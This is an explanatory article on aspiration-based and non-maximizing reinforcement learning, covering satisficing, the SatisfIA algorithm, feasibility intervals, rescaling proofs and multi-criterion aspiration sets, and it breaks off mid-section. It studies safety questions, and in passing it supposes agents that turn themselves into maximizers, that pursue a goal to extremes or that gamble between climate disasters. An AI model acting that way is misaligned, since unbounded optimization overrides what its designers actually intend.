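# Aspiration-based and non-maximizing reinforcement learning algorithms

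## Returns, targets and four different goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. A smaller family is designed instead to bring the expected sum to a stated value or into a stated range, to keep several quantities within acceptable bounds, to pass a threshold as often as possible, or to choose an option that is good enough. Designers of these algorithms often call the target an aspiration. The word came into the study of decisions from psychology, and researchers have since used it for two rather different things.

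### States, rewards and values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

Suppose a garden robot starts each episode (one complete run) in a yard, where it can either sweep or walk to the orchard. Sweeping gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Walking gives a reward of 1, for fallen fruit along the way. Half the time the orchard gate is shut and the episode ends there. If the gate is open, the robot can pick the large tree for a reward of 8 or the small one for a reward of 2, and either choice ends the episode.

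The return is the sum of the rewards. A robot that walks, finds the gate open and picks the large tree has a return of 9. In longer problems later rewards usually count for less, and Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general form:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the episode never ends. Discounting also favors reaching rewards sooner. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The garden episode has at most two steps, so γ can be 1.

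A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The Bellman equation ties each value to the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

R is the expected reward for the step, and p is the probability of the next state. If the robot tosses a fair coin at every choice, the orchard is worth (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Walking is worth 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 and sweeping is worth 3, so the yard is worth their average, 3.25.

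Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the values under the best policy. The orchard is now worth 8, and walking and the yard are each worth 5. With a minimum instead, all three are worth 2. From the yard, the robot can mix actions to reach any expected return from 2 to 5, but none outside that range. This range is the yard's feasibility interval, so a target of 4 is feasible there but a target of 6 is not. A maximizing agent needs only the upper end of the interval, but the single-quantity version of the method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima et al., 2024) uses both ends.

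Calculating all these sums requires a world model, a representation of how likely each state is to follow each action. An agent without one has to estimate the values from experience.

### Three options and a target of 5

Write G for the return and τ for the target. Four goals that sound alike are then:

1. Maximize the expected return: make E[G] as large as possible.
2. At least the target: E[G] ≥ τ.
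3. Exactly the target: E[G] = τ.
4. Maximize the probability of reaching the target: make P(G ≥ τ) as large as possible.

A single decision is enough to show how the four goals differ. An agent with a target of 5 chooses once among three options and may randomize. Researchers call a problem with one state and several actions a bandit, after the slot machine.

| Option | Payoff | Mean | Chance of 5 or more |
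|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 for sure | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| C | 20 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.3 |

A and B both have an expected return of 4 and C has 6, so an agent that maximizes the expected return takes C. If the expected return must be at least 5, the agent can take C or any mix that gives C at least half the weight. If it must be exactly 5, C gets half the weight and the other half can be divided between A and B in any way. An agent that maximizes the probability of reaching 5 takes B, although B alone misses both targets for the expected return.

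The target "exactly 5" applies to the average return, and no single run returns exactly 5. If the agent mixes A and C equally, it gets nothing in 35% of runs and at least 5 in 15%. If it mixes B and C equally, it gets nothing in 65% of runs and at least 5 in 35%. Both mixes meet the target perfectly, so the agent needs another criterion to choose between them.

Changing the target also affects the goals differently. With a target of 7, no policy meets "at least" or "exactly", because no mix averages more than 6. "Exactly" can also fail when the target is too low, since no mix averages 3. For the probability goal, some policy is always optimal, but the best choice changes abruptly with the target. It is A for a target of 4, which A always reaches, B for targets above 4 and up to 10, and C for targets above 10 and up to 20. Above 20, every option has probability zero, so the goal doesn't favor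 any of them.

Only two of the four goals avoid maximization. The probability goal is ordinary maximization with a different reward, 1 for a return that reaches the target and 0 for anything less, as a commenter observed under Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The LessWrong entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This AI prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to a 0.999 probability, so it always has a reason to put more effort into making sure.

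Capping the reward does not help either if the agent still maximizes the capped amount. If every return above 5 counts as 5, the means become 4 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so the agent takes A, the only option that can never reach 5.

The "at least" and "exactly" goals are constraints on the policy. No choice of rewards for outcomes makes them equivalent to maximizing expected reward, because expected reward is linear in the mixing weights. If the equal mix of A and C had the highest expected reward, A alone and C alone would score just as high. But A alone averages 4, which misses the target under either goal.

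### Why give up the maximum

The main reason not to maximize is distrust of the reward. Designers can write down only part of what they care about, and an agent that maximizes that part may do so at the expense of the rest. In an abstract included in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor gives the example of a maximizer that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. The SatisfIA project, which designs agents that aim for target ranges, appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The hope is that an agent with an easier goal can use the slack to act more safely, but the three options show that an easier goal isn't enough to ensure this, since under "exactly 5" the agent still takes the riskiest gamble half the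 time. Engineers have a more everyday reason. In many design problems, as Reverdy and Leonard point out, any design that meets the specifications will do, and when several performance measures trade off in complicated ways, it may be unclear what the optimum is.

### Satisficing, and why a maximizer qualifies

Much of this work draws on an older idea that the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing. As his Nobel lecture (1978) describes it, a decision maker who has to search for alternatives forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to look for, then takes the first one that meets it. Simon noted that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

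Simon was concerned with how much calculation a choice requires, not with the danger of a bad objective. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) estimates that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Looking only for a clearly won position, instead of the best move, cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. The paper compares this with linear programming, where requiring the payoff to exceed a given amount adds just one more inequality, and once a plan satisfies it nobody has to check whether a better plan exists.

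The "at least" goal keeps Simon's threshold but drops the search. A maximizer meets this goal whenever any policy can, because if some policy has an expected return of 5 or more, so does the policy with the highest expected return. In the pink car example from the *Mild optimization* entry, a rule that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 also accepts one that raises the probability of a pink car to 0.99999999. Armstrong argues that an agent able to rewrite itself may even find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to meet its threshold. That conclusion depends on what "satisficer" means, and Armstrong agreed in the discussion under the post that the word has no single rigorous definition. Regardless of how the word is defined, an "at least" goal permits moderation without requiring it, whereas an "exactly" goal rules out the maximizer whenever the target is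 below the maximum.

Armstrong added a reader's example to the post. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The game starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she declines that, she is offered 10. If she plans to accept the first offer of 9 or more, her expected prize before the toss is only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. If she plans to hold out for 10, it is 9. The problem may be that her target stays at 9 after the toss. Once she has won, she needs 10 to make up for the branch in which she would have got 8. An agent with a target for its expected return therefore has to work out a new target at each step, using a rule known as aspiration propagation. Armstrong and the reader instead took the example as a case where a satisficer would have to turn itself into a maximizer.

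### A target as the goal, or as a way to earn more

In the work described so far, the agent aims for a target instead of the maximum. In a second tradition, the agent still wants as much reward as possible, and uses an aspiration as a practical way to get it, adjusting the aspiration in light of its results. The SatisfIA researchers explicitly distinguish the two uses in their glossary. For their own work, they reject the assumption that the agent is trying to get as much reward as possible.

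Simon's 1955 paper illustrates both uses with the example of someone selling a house. In the body of the paper, the seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory, and needs nothing more to decide. In the appendix, the seller sets a new acceptance price each day to maximize the expected sale price. Simon derives the rule that today's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by waiting.

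Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, and must sell the house by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. The acceptance price on the second day is therefore $15,000, and the expected sale price from that day on is ½ × 20,000 + ½ × 15,000 = $17,500. That becomes the acceptance price for the first day. The seller satisfices, in the sense of taking the first offer that is good enough, but also maximizes the expected sale price by setting each day's acceptance price this way.

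This calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers. Simon suggests that a seller who lacks them will start with a high price, watch the offers, and raise or lower the price by feel. In his Nobel lecture, he allowed that choice with adaptive aspirations might amount to optimal choice in the long run, once search costs are included. Much of the later literature judges satisficing against that standard. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of this work and finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimization when the decision maker faces known risks, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. This finding is useful when a target is a means to earning more, but has little bearing when reaching the target is itself the goal.

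The difference matters in practice when the target is easy to exceed. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C and starts with an aspiration of 5. If the aspiration is a means, the agent learns that C averages 6, raises its aspiration to 6, and settles on C. If the goal is exactly 5, the agent treats an average of 6 as an error of 1 and corrects it by choosing C less often.

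## Meeting a target for the expected return

The SatisfIA project designs agents whose expected return exactly equals a target when they act many times in a world where chance plays a part. Its basic algorithm can meet any target that some policy can reach, provided the agent's world model is correct. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the project, and about 15 volunteers work on it part-time. Its partners are the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and two programs that bring newcomers into AI safety research, AI Safety Camp and SPAR.

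### From learning to planning

The work started in 2023, when Clément Dumas, during a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig, adapted standard learning algorithms so that an agent would aim for a stated expected return instead of the largest one. Many of the difficulties came from the learning itself and had little to do with aspirations, so Heitzig switched to planning, in which the agent already has a world model and uses it to calculate what to do. This let the team study the decision rule separately from learning.

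The researchers assume, for the sake of argument, that nobody should let a highly capable agent maximize any function of the state or history of the world, though it may maximize other things, such as the randomness of its own policy within limits. They also assume that programmers should write the decision rule themselves rather than let it emerge from training, so that they know its properties in advance. This excludes agents whose whole policy is one large neural network. For now, the researchers also assume a good world model and leave learning for later.

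Heitzig has since relaxed the rule against maximizing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the planning approach and the given world model, but its agent "softly maximizes" a measure of how well people can attain whatever goals they might have. The agent is more likely to choose actions that score higher, but it isn't certain to choose the best one.

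### Which targets are feasible

The aspiration-based agent tracks an evaluation metric, which can be any quantity that changes as the agent acts, such as the number of apples in a kitchen, the global mean temperature or the position of a robot's thumb. More of this quantity need not be better. The return is the metric's total change over an episode.

The project's main example is a household robot that shops for apples about once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so if it has x apples left, it asks the robot for 26 − x. The household doesn't mind getting slightly too many one week and slightly too few the next, so a target for the average suits the task.

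In the simplest version, the robot starts at home and can walk to the market, take the bus, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while the bus does so with probability 2/3. If the bus is late, the robot comes home with nothing. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples each, and the episode ends.

Before acting, the robot solves the Bellman equation twice, as in the garden example. Taking the maximum over actions gives Vmax(s) and Qmax(s,a), and taking the minimum gives Vmin(s) and Qmin(s,a). The reward r(s,a,s′) is now the change in the metric, and there is no discounting. The calculation runs backward from the end of the episode, where Vmax and Vmin are both 0. The market's feasibility interval is 3 to 6 apples. The three options at home then have these intervals:

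| Action | Lowest expected return | Highest expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The home's interval is 0 to 6, the lowest and highest of these numbers. The simplest way for the agent to meet any target in this interval is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize for the whole episode. For a target of 2.5, it would maximize with probability 5/12 and minimize with probability 7/12.

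Randomizing in this way meets every feasible target in expectation, but the individual outcomes can be terrible. Suppose someone asks a powerful agent to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. If the agent could make the planet either 10 degrees too cold or 10 degrees too warm, it could meet the target in expectation by tossing a fair coin to choose between these two disasters.

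The robot could also toss a new coin at every step, choosing the action with the highest possible return with probability p and the one with the lowest otherwise. Some value of p always gives the right average. An average of 2.5 apples requires p(3 + 3p) = 2.5, so p is about 0.54. It is unclear how to calculate p in a larger world. The robot would also still take an extreme action at every step.

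### The algorithm step by step

The SatisfIA algorithm looks for actions in between. Write τ(s) for the aspiration in state s and τ(s,a) for the aspiration that the agent would have if it took action a there. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It sets τ(s,a) for every action to the value in that action's feasibility interval that is closest to τ(s). If τ(s) is inside the interval, it stays the same. Otherwise it moves to the nearer end.
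2. It picks an under-achieving action a⁻, with τ(s,a⁻) ≤ τ(s), and an over-achieving action a⁺, with τ(s,a⁺) ≥ τ(s).
3. It calculates q = [τ(s) − τ(s,a⁻)] / [τ(s,a⁺) − τ(s,a⁻)].
4. It takes a⁺ with probability q and a⁻ with probability 1 − q.
5. It works out how far up the chosen action's interval the aspiration lies: λ = [τ(s,a) − Qmin(s,a)] / [Qmax(s,a) − Qmin(s,a)].
6. When it sees the next state s′, it sets the new aspiration to the same relative position there: τ(s′) = Vmin(s′) + λ [Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)].

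The last two steps do the rescaling. If q or λ comes out as 0/0, any value between 0 and 1 works, and the researchers use 1/2. Step 2 always succeeds for a feasible aspiration, because some action's interval reaches the top of the state's interval and some action's reaches the bottom.

If the target is 2.5 apples, the aspiration for taking the bus is also 2.5, because the bus interval contains it. The aspiration for walking is 3, the closest value walking allows, and for staying at home it is 0.

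Suppose the robot picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and the bus as the over-achieving one. The bus matches the aspiration exactly, so q = 1 and the robot takes the bus for certain. The aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the robot's aspiration at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If the bus is late, the aspiration is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5, which equals the original aspiration. To average 3.75 at the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

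Now suppose the robot picks walking as the over-achieving action. Then q = 2.5/3 = 5/6, so it walks with probability 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. If it walks, its aspiration is 3, the lowest value possible at the market, and it buys one pack. The average is again 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

With a target of 3.5, both the walking interval and the bus interval contain the aspiration. If the robot picks these two, it can choose between them with any probability, for example by tossing a fair coin. If it walks, its aspiration at the market is still 3.5. If it takes the bus, its aspiration there rises to 5.25 to make up for the days when the bus is late.

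So the robot can arrive at the same market with different aspirations, and it has to remember its current one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* calls this a memory-based policy. It also notes that memory never enlarges the range of feasible targets, because every memory-based policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected return. In this example, the counterpart tosses the same coin at home and then buys two packs with probability 0.4, however it reached the market. It gets there with probability 5/6 and then buys 4.2 apples on average, so its expected return is again 3.5. Remembering the aspiration makes it easy to find the right probabilities one step at a time.

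### Why the average comes out right

The algorithm's expected return provably equals the aspiration if the world model predicts the transitions correctly, the world is finite and has no cycles, and the initial aspiration lies in the initial state's feasibility interval.

"No cycles" means that the agent can never return to a state it has left. Any task with a fixed deadline meets this condition, because the state can include the time. A robot that comes back to the same room an hour later is then in a different state. The researchers expect the idea to carry over to worlds with cycles or no time limit, but applying it there requires checking that the expected values exist.

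The proof works backward from the end of the episode:

- In a final state, the only feasible aspiration is 0. The remaining return is also 0, so the claim holds there.
- Now take an earlier state and assume that the claim holds for every state that can come next. After action a, the expected return is the average of r(s,a,s′) + τ(s′) over the possible next states. The position λ is the same for all of them, so this average lies at position λ between the average of r + Vmin and the average of r + Vmax. By the Bellman equation, those two averages are Qmin(s,a) and Qmax(s,a). The value at position λ between them is τ(s,a), because that is how the agent calculated λ.
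- The agent takes a⁺ with probability q and a⁻ with probability 1 − q. The expected return from the state is therefore q τ(s,a⁺) + (1 − q) τ(s,a⁻), and the formula for q makes this equal to τ(s).

Since the world is finite and has no cycles, repeating the last two steps eventually covers the initial state.

The value of λ must not depend on which next state occurs. If the agent chose a higher position after good luck and a lower one after bad luck, the averages in the second step would no longer match.

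The proof also holds however the agent picks its two candidates in step 2, whether at random or by a secondary criterion such as a safety measure. This freedom is the project's main reason for using aspirations.

If the evaluation metric is 1 for acceptable final states and 0 for everything else, the expected return is the probability of success. By the same theorem, an agent with an aspiration of 0.95 then succeeds with probability 0.95.

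### Why subtracting the reward is not enough

An obvious alternative to rescaling is to subtract what the agent has already received. A robot that wants 10 apples and has 4 then aims for 6 more. The post *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), which came out of Dumas's internship, calls this a hard update. With a discount factor γ, it is

τₜ₊₁ = (τₜ − rₜ₊₁) / γ

According to the post, aspirations must be consistent and stay feasible for the expected return to match the target. They are consistent if the current aspiration equals the expected value of the next reward plus the discounted next aspiration. A hard update ensures consistency by construction, but it doesn't ensure that aspirations stay feasible.

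*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) gives an example with a target of 10 and no discounting. The first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, the agent has already received 15, so its new aspiration is −5. It cannot lose 5, so the episode ends with a return of 15. In the other, it has received 1, aims for 9 more and gets exactly that, for a return of 10. The average return is 12.5, which is above the target even though the agent knew all the rewards and probabilities.

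The agent wrongly aims for 10 in the second case. It should aim lower to offset the 15 in the first. Suppose the only alternative to the reward of 9 is a reward of 1. The second case can then return anything from 2 to 10 on average, and the first action has a feasibility interval from 8.5 to 12.5. The target of 10 lies 3/8 of the way up this interval. Rescaling gives an aspiration of 1 + 3/8 × 8 = 4 after the first reward, so the second case returns 1 + 4 = 5 on average. The overall average is ½ × 15 + ½ × 5 = 10.

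A hard update can also make the expected return fall short of the target. The garden robot introduced earlier gets 1 for walking to the orchard, where the gate is open half the time and the trees are worth 2 and 8. With a target of 4, a hard update sets the orchard aspiration to 3. The robot can average 3 if the gate is open but gets nothing if it is shut, so its expected return is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Rescaling raises the orchard aspiration to 6, which brings the expected return to 1 + ½ × 6 = 4.

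The walking action's interval, 2 to 5, already includes the reward of 1, and the orchard's interval, 2 to 8, does not, so the rescaling rule has no separate step to subtract it. Rescaling gives a different result from subtracting the reward from the action's aspiration only when the next state or the reward depends on chance.

Rescaling gives the correct overall average, but it can move individual runs away from the target. When the gate is open, the garden robot averages 4 with a hard update and 7 with rescaling. Someone who cares about each run separately might prefer the hard update, even though its overall average is wrong. Rescaling also needs accurate values for both ends of every interval. A planner can calculate these values, but a learning agent has only estimates, and in Dumas's experiments hard updates were more stable.

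### What a correct average leaves open

In a comment on *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a reader worried that a very powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to make sure it harvested exactly the stated number of apples. The reply was that the agent aims for that number as an average over many trials and disregards the probability of harvesting exactly that many. This answers the worry, but it also means the guarantee restricts any single trial very little.

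Three plans for a target of 2.5 apples show how much can vary:

| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, otherwise stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Take the bus and buy two packs with probability 1/4, otherwise one | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |
| Maximize with probability 5/12, otherwise minimize | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |

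All three plans meet the target exactly. The basic algorithm can produce either of the first two, depending on which candidates it picks. The third is the apple equivalent of the coin toss in the climate example.

For a weekly shopping trip, any of the three might be tolerable. According to the discussion under the post, an agent can be expected to meet its targets on average if it faces many tasks, their chance events are sufficiently independent, and the returns are bounded. A task like restoring the climate happens only once, so no later trial can balance a bad result.

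The algorithm doesn't rule out extreme behavior either. When an action's interval doesn't contain the aspiration, step 1 moves the aspiration to one end of the interval. Its relative position is then 0 or 1, and rescaling keeps it there. If the agent takes that action, it minimizes or maximizes the expected return for the rest of the episode. This is harmless at the market, where minimizing means buying a single pack. But if an agent managing the planet's temperature took an action that made the planet too warm on every feasible path, it would then cool the planet as hard as it could.

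One remedy is to replace the maximizing and minimizing policies with two more moderate reference policies and use their values as the ends of the intervals. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* shows that the guarantee still holds as long as the target lies between the two reference values. Dumas noticed that his own consistency proof also works with any suitable lower and upper bounds. Using more moderate policies narrows the range of possible targets. If one reference policy is to stay at home and the other is to walk and buy one pack, the robot can aim for anything from 0 to 3 apples, but no longer for 5.

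Another remedy is to rescale the aspiration in step 1 too, instead of moving it to the closest value in each action's interval. The aspiration then has the same relative position in each action's interval as it had in the state's interval. This keeps aspirations away from the ends of the intervals, but it can add a lot of needless variance. Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple a day for two days and wants one apple in total. The target is halfway up the initial interval of 0 to 2. Buying nothing on the first day has an interval of 0 to 1 and gets an aspiration of 0.5, while buying an apple has an interval of 1 to 2 and gets 1.5. The robot therefore chooses between them with equal probability. Its aspiration on the second day is 0.5 in either case, so it again chooses with equal probability. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

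The basic algorithm avoids this. Both intervals contain 1, so both actions keep an aspiration of exactly 1. The robot's aspiration for the second day is 0 if it buys an apple on the first day and 1 if it doesn't, so it is certain to end up with one apple. The researchers chose the basic version for this reason, even though it sometimes pushes an aspiration to the end of an interval.

All of this depends on the world model being accurate. If the robot believes that the bus arrives in time with probability 2/3 but the true probability is 1/2, the bus plan yields 1.875 apples on average instead of 2.5. The basic algorithm doesn't detect the shortfall because it never compares the apples received with the apples expected. The plan that mixes walking with staying at home still averages 2.5 because it doesn't use the bus.

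## Target ranges and targets on several quantities at once

A household that asks for 2.5 apples a week on average would probably be just as happy with 2.4 or 2.6. Insisting on exactly 2.5 rules out almost every policy, and changing a single probability slightly in a policy that meets the target is usually enough to make it miss. A target range allows many more policies and leaves room for small changes. The SatisfIA researchers prefer ranges because a policy that has to be very precise is also very unusual, and they suspect that unusual policies are more likely to be dangerous.

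### From a value to an interval

When the target is a range, the agent carries an aspiration interval from step to step instead of a single number. Each action gets its own aspiration interval, the one within the action's feasibility interval that is closest to the state's aspiration interval. It is as wide as the state's interval if there is room, and otherwise it fills the action's whole feasibility interval.

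The agent then picks one action whose midpoint is at or below the state's and one whose midpoint is at or above it, and sets their probabilities so that the two midpoints average to the state's. When it sees the next state, it rescales both ends of the interval as it did a single value before.

The apple robot now has a target of 2 to 3 apples on average. Walking can return 3 to 6 apples, so its aspiration interval is 3 to 4. Staying at home can only return 0. The midpoints for the two actions are 3.5 and 0, so the robot walks with probability 5/7 to average 2.5, the midpoint of the target. If walking then returns anything from 3 to 4 apples on average, the overall average is between 2.14 and 2.86, which is within the target.

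The limit on width keeps the mix inside the state's interval. When an agent mixes two intervals, the result has the weighted average of their midpoints and of their widths. If neither is wider than the state's interval, the mix isn't either, and since it has the same midpoint as the state's interval, it must lie inside. If walking had received its whole feasibility interval, 3 to 6, the midpoint would be 4.5, the robot would walk with probability 5/9, and the mix would run from 1.67 to 3.33. A robot that always bought one pack would then meet its aspiration at the market and still miss the household's target. With the limit, the backward proof for a single target also holds for intervals, under the same assumptions.

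The robot's expected return is exactly 2.5, the middle of the range, because the midpoints balance at every step and rescaling preserves them. This version therefore doesn't use the slack the range allows in the average, but the range does keep aspirations away from the ends of the feasibility intervals. With the single target, a robot that walked had to minimize at the market, whereas with the range, walking gets 3 to 4 and the robot buys a second pack with probability 1/6.

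### Several quantities at once

Many tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any combination, for at most one euro apiece. With d evaluation metrics, the expected return is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and the aspiration is a set of acceptable points. The user specifies the trade-offs by choosing the shape of this set, and the agent never combines the metrics into a single score.

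Suppose a robot has to carry a tray past a vase. If it hurries, it always delivers the tray on time but breaks the vase with probability 0.3. If it goes slowly, it delivers on time with probability 0.7 and never breaks the vase. If it waits, it neither delivers the tray nor breaks the vase. The owner wants the probability of on-time delivery to be at least 0.8 and the probability of breakage to be at most 0.15. Each metric is 1 when its event happens and 0 otherwise, so these are limits on the metrics' expected totals.

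Neither always hurrying nor always going slowly meets both limits. If the robot hurries with probability w and otherwise goes slowly, it succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3w and breaks the vase with probability 0.3w. It meets the first limit if w is at least 1/3 and the second if w is at most 1/2, so any w in that range works.

The aspiration set must be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Randomizing between policies averages their points, so convexity ensures that a mix of acceptable policies is also acceptable. The feasibility set, which replaces the feasibility interval, is always convex. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomize and need no memory.

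However, the shape can have a great many corners. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) constructed problems with n states and only two probabilities to trade off, in which the number of corners grows faster than any power of n. Calculating the exact shape in every state would soon become impractical for an agent.

The algorithm therefore works with a simpler shape inside the feasibility set. It selects d + 1 reference policies and calculates each one's expected totals from every state and after every action. Each time, the d + 1 resulting points span a simplex, which is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. In the tray example, the policies of hurrying, going slowly and waiting give a triangle with corners (1, 0.3), (0.7, 0) and (0, 0). The part of the owner's aspiration inside it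 is a much smaller triangle, with corners (0.8, 0.1), (0.85, 0.15) and (0.8, 0.15).

### Choosing an action

In a state with an aspiration set, the agent does the following:

1. It draws a line from the center of the aspiration set to each corner of the state's simplex, and lists the actions whose own simplices touch that line. Each list contains at least one action, the one that the corner's reference policy would take.
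2. It picks one candidate from each list and one more, the free candidate, from all the actions. Any rule can make these picks.
3. It gives each candidate a copy of the aspiration set, shifted until it fits into that action's simplex and shrunk if necessary. The copies for the listed candidates move toward their corners. The copy for the free candidate moves toward the middle of that action's simplex.
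4. It looks for probabilities for the candidates such that the mix of their sets lies inside the state's aspiration set. Among all the solutions, it takes the one that gives the free candidate the highest probability.
5. It draws an action with these probabilities and remembers that action's set.

Step 4 is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard methods solve it quickly. It always has a solution because the center of the aspiration set lies inside the simplex. The shifts toward the corners can therefore be weighted so that they cancel out, and the mixed set is then inside the original one.

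The tray example has only one decision, and each action's simplex is a single point. If the free candidate is going slowly, the linear program assigns probability 2/3 to going slowly and 1/3 to hurrying. If the free candidate is hurrying, hurrying gets probability 1/2. Waiting gets at most 1/14, and only if the robot hurries half the time to compensate. A safety rule that picks the free candidate can therefore influence the robot's behavior strongly or hardly at all, depending on how well its choice fits the aspiration.

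Smaller action sets leave more room in step 4, which gives the free candidate a higher probability. But if the sets shrink too early, the agent has little freedom in later steps. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* suggests scaling the set by at most (1 − 1/T)^(1/d) when T steps remain, so that its volume falls by the same amount at each step and reaches zero at the end. In a sample run on a five-by-five grid, with ten steps and two randomly generated metrics, the final point was inside the initial aspiration set.

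### Carrying the set to the next state

With one metric, the agent keeps its aspiration at the same relative position in the next interval. In a d-dimensional simplex, a point's relative position is given by d + 1 weights, one per corner. The agent finds the weights that make its aspiration a weighted average of the corners of the action's simplex, then applies the same weights to the corners of the next state's simplex to get its new aspiration.

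Suppose the tray has to go through a hall that is clear half the time and crowded half the time, and the robot finds out which only when it enters. Each entry below gives the probability of success, then that of breakage:

| Hall | Hurry | Go slowly | Wait | Half hurry, half go slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Crowded | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
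| Average | 1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.85, 0.15 |

An aspiration of (0.85, 0.15) on entering the hall lies halfway between the values of hurrying and going slowly. It becomes (0.95, 0.05) if the hall is clear and (0.75, 0.25) if it is crowded, and these two average to the original aspiration. This works for any weights because each corner is the value of a fixed policy, so by the Bellman equation the corners average in the same way.

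If the agent mapped every point of a whole set in this way, the set would stretch differently in each next state, and the average of the stretched copies could be larger than the original set. So the agent maps only the center and places a copy of the set, with its original size and shape, around the new center. Averaging identical copies of a convex set gives the same set. If a copy sticks out of the next state's simplex, the agent shrinks it until it fits, which can only make the average smaller. When the robot enters the hall with the small triangle as its aspiration set, the copy fits unchanged if the hall is clear but has to shrink to 5/7 of its size if the hall is crowded.

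The agent could instead cut off the parts that stick out. This keeps the sets larger, but each cut can add faces and corners, and according to the paper's supplement, this will probably require more computation.

### What is proved and what it costs

Under the same assumptions as for a single target, the expected totals provably lie in the aspiration set whenever that set overlaps the initial state's reference simplex. The construction also assumes that no simplex is flat (a triangle, for example, is flat if its three corners lie on one line).

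Before an episode, the agent evaluates each reference policy in one backward pass, which takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time per step doesn't depend on the number of states. If the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time O(d⁴|A|L), where d is the number of metrics, |A| is the number of actions and L depends on the numerical precision. Doubling the number of metrics therefore multiplies this bound by 16. Updating the set afterward takes O(d³L).

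The simplex condition matters because the general bound grows with the number of corners to the power 1.5. Separate limits on each of d metrics, like the owner's limits on success and breakage, form a box with 2^d corners. Two metrics give only four corners, which is not a problem, but ten give 1,024. The user could avoid this by choosing a simplex inside the box, but that would rule out some acceptable results.

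Suitable reference policies always exist for a feasible aspiration, but nobody has proved how long the proposed search takes to find them. The search starts from a feasible point in the aspiration set. Each round works backward through the world to build a policy whose totals lie roughly in a chosen direction from that point. The next round aims toward the side that the policies found so far leave uncovered. The search stops when the totals of d + 1 policies surround the point.

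The researchers conjecture that the average number of rounds is proportional to d. They tested this on random trees with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, running 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. The average was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if every round returned a point in a random direction. Random trees are a narrow test because metrics in real tasks are often correlated. The search compares angles, so expressing prices in cents instead of euros can change which policies it finds.

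### "At least" goals and quantilizers

With a single metric, the reference policies can be the ones that minimize and maximize it. The linear program then mixes the free candidate with at most one other action, which shifts the average in the opposite direction.

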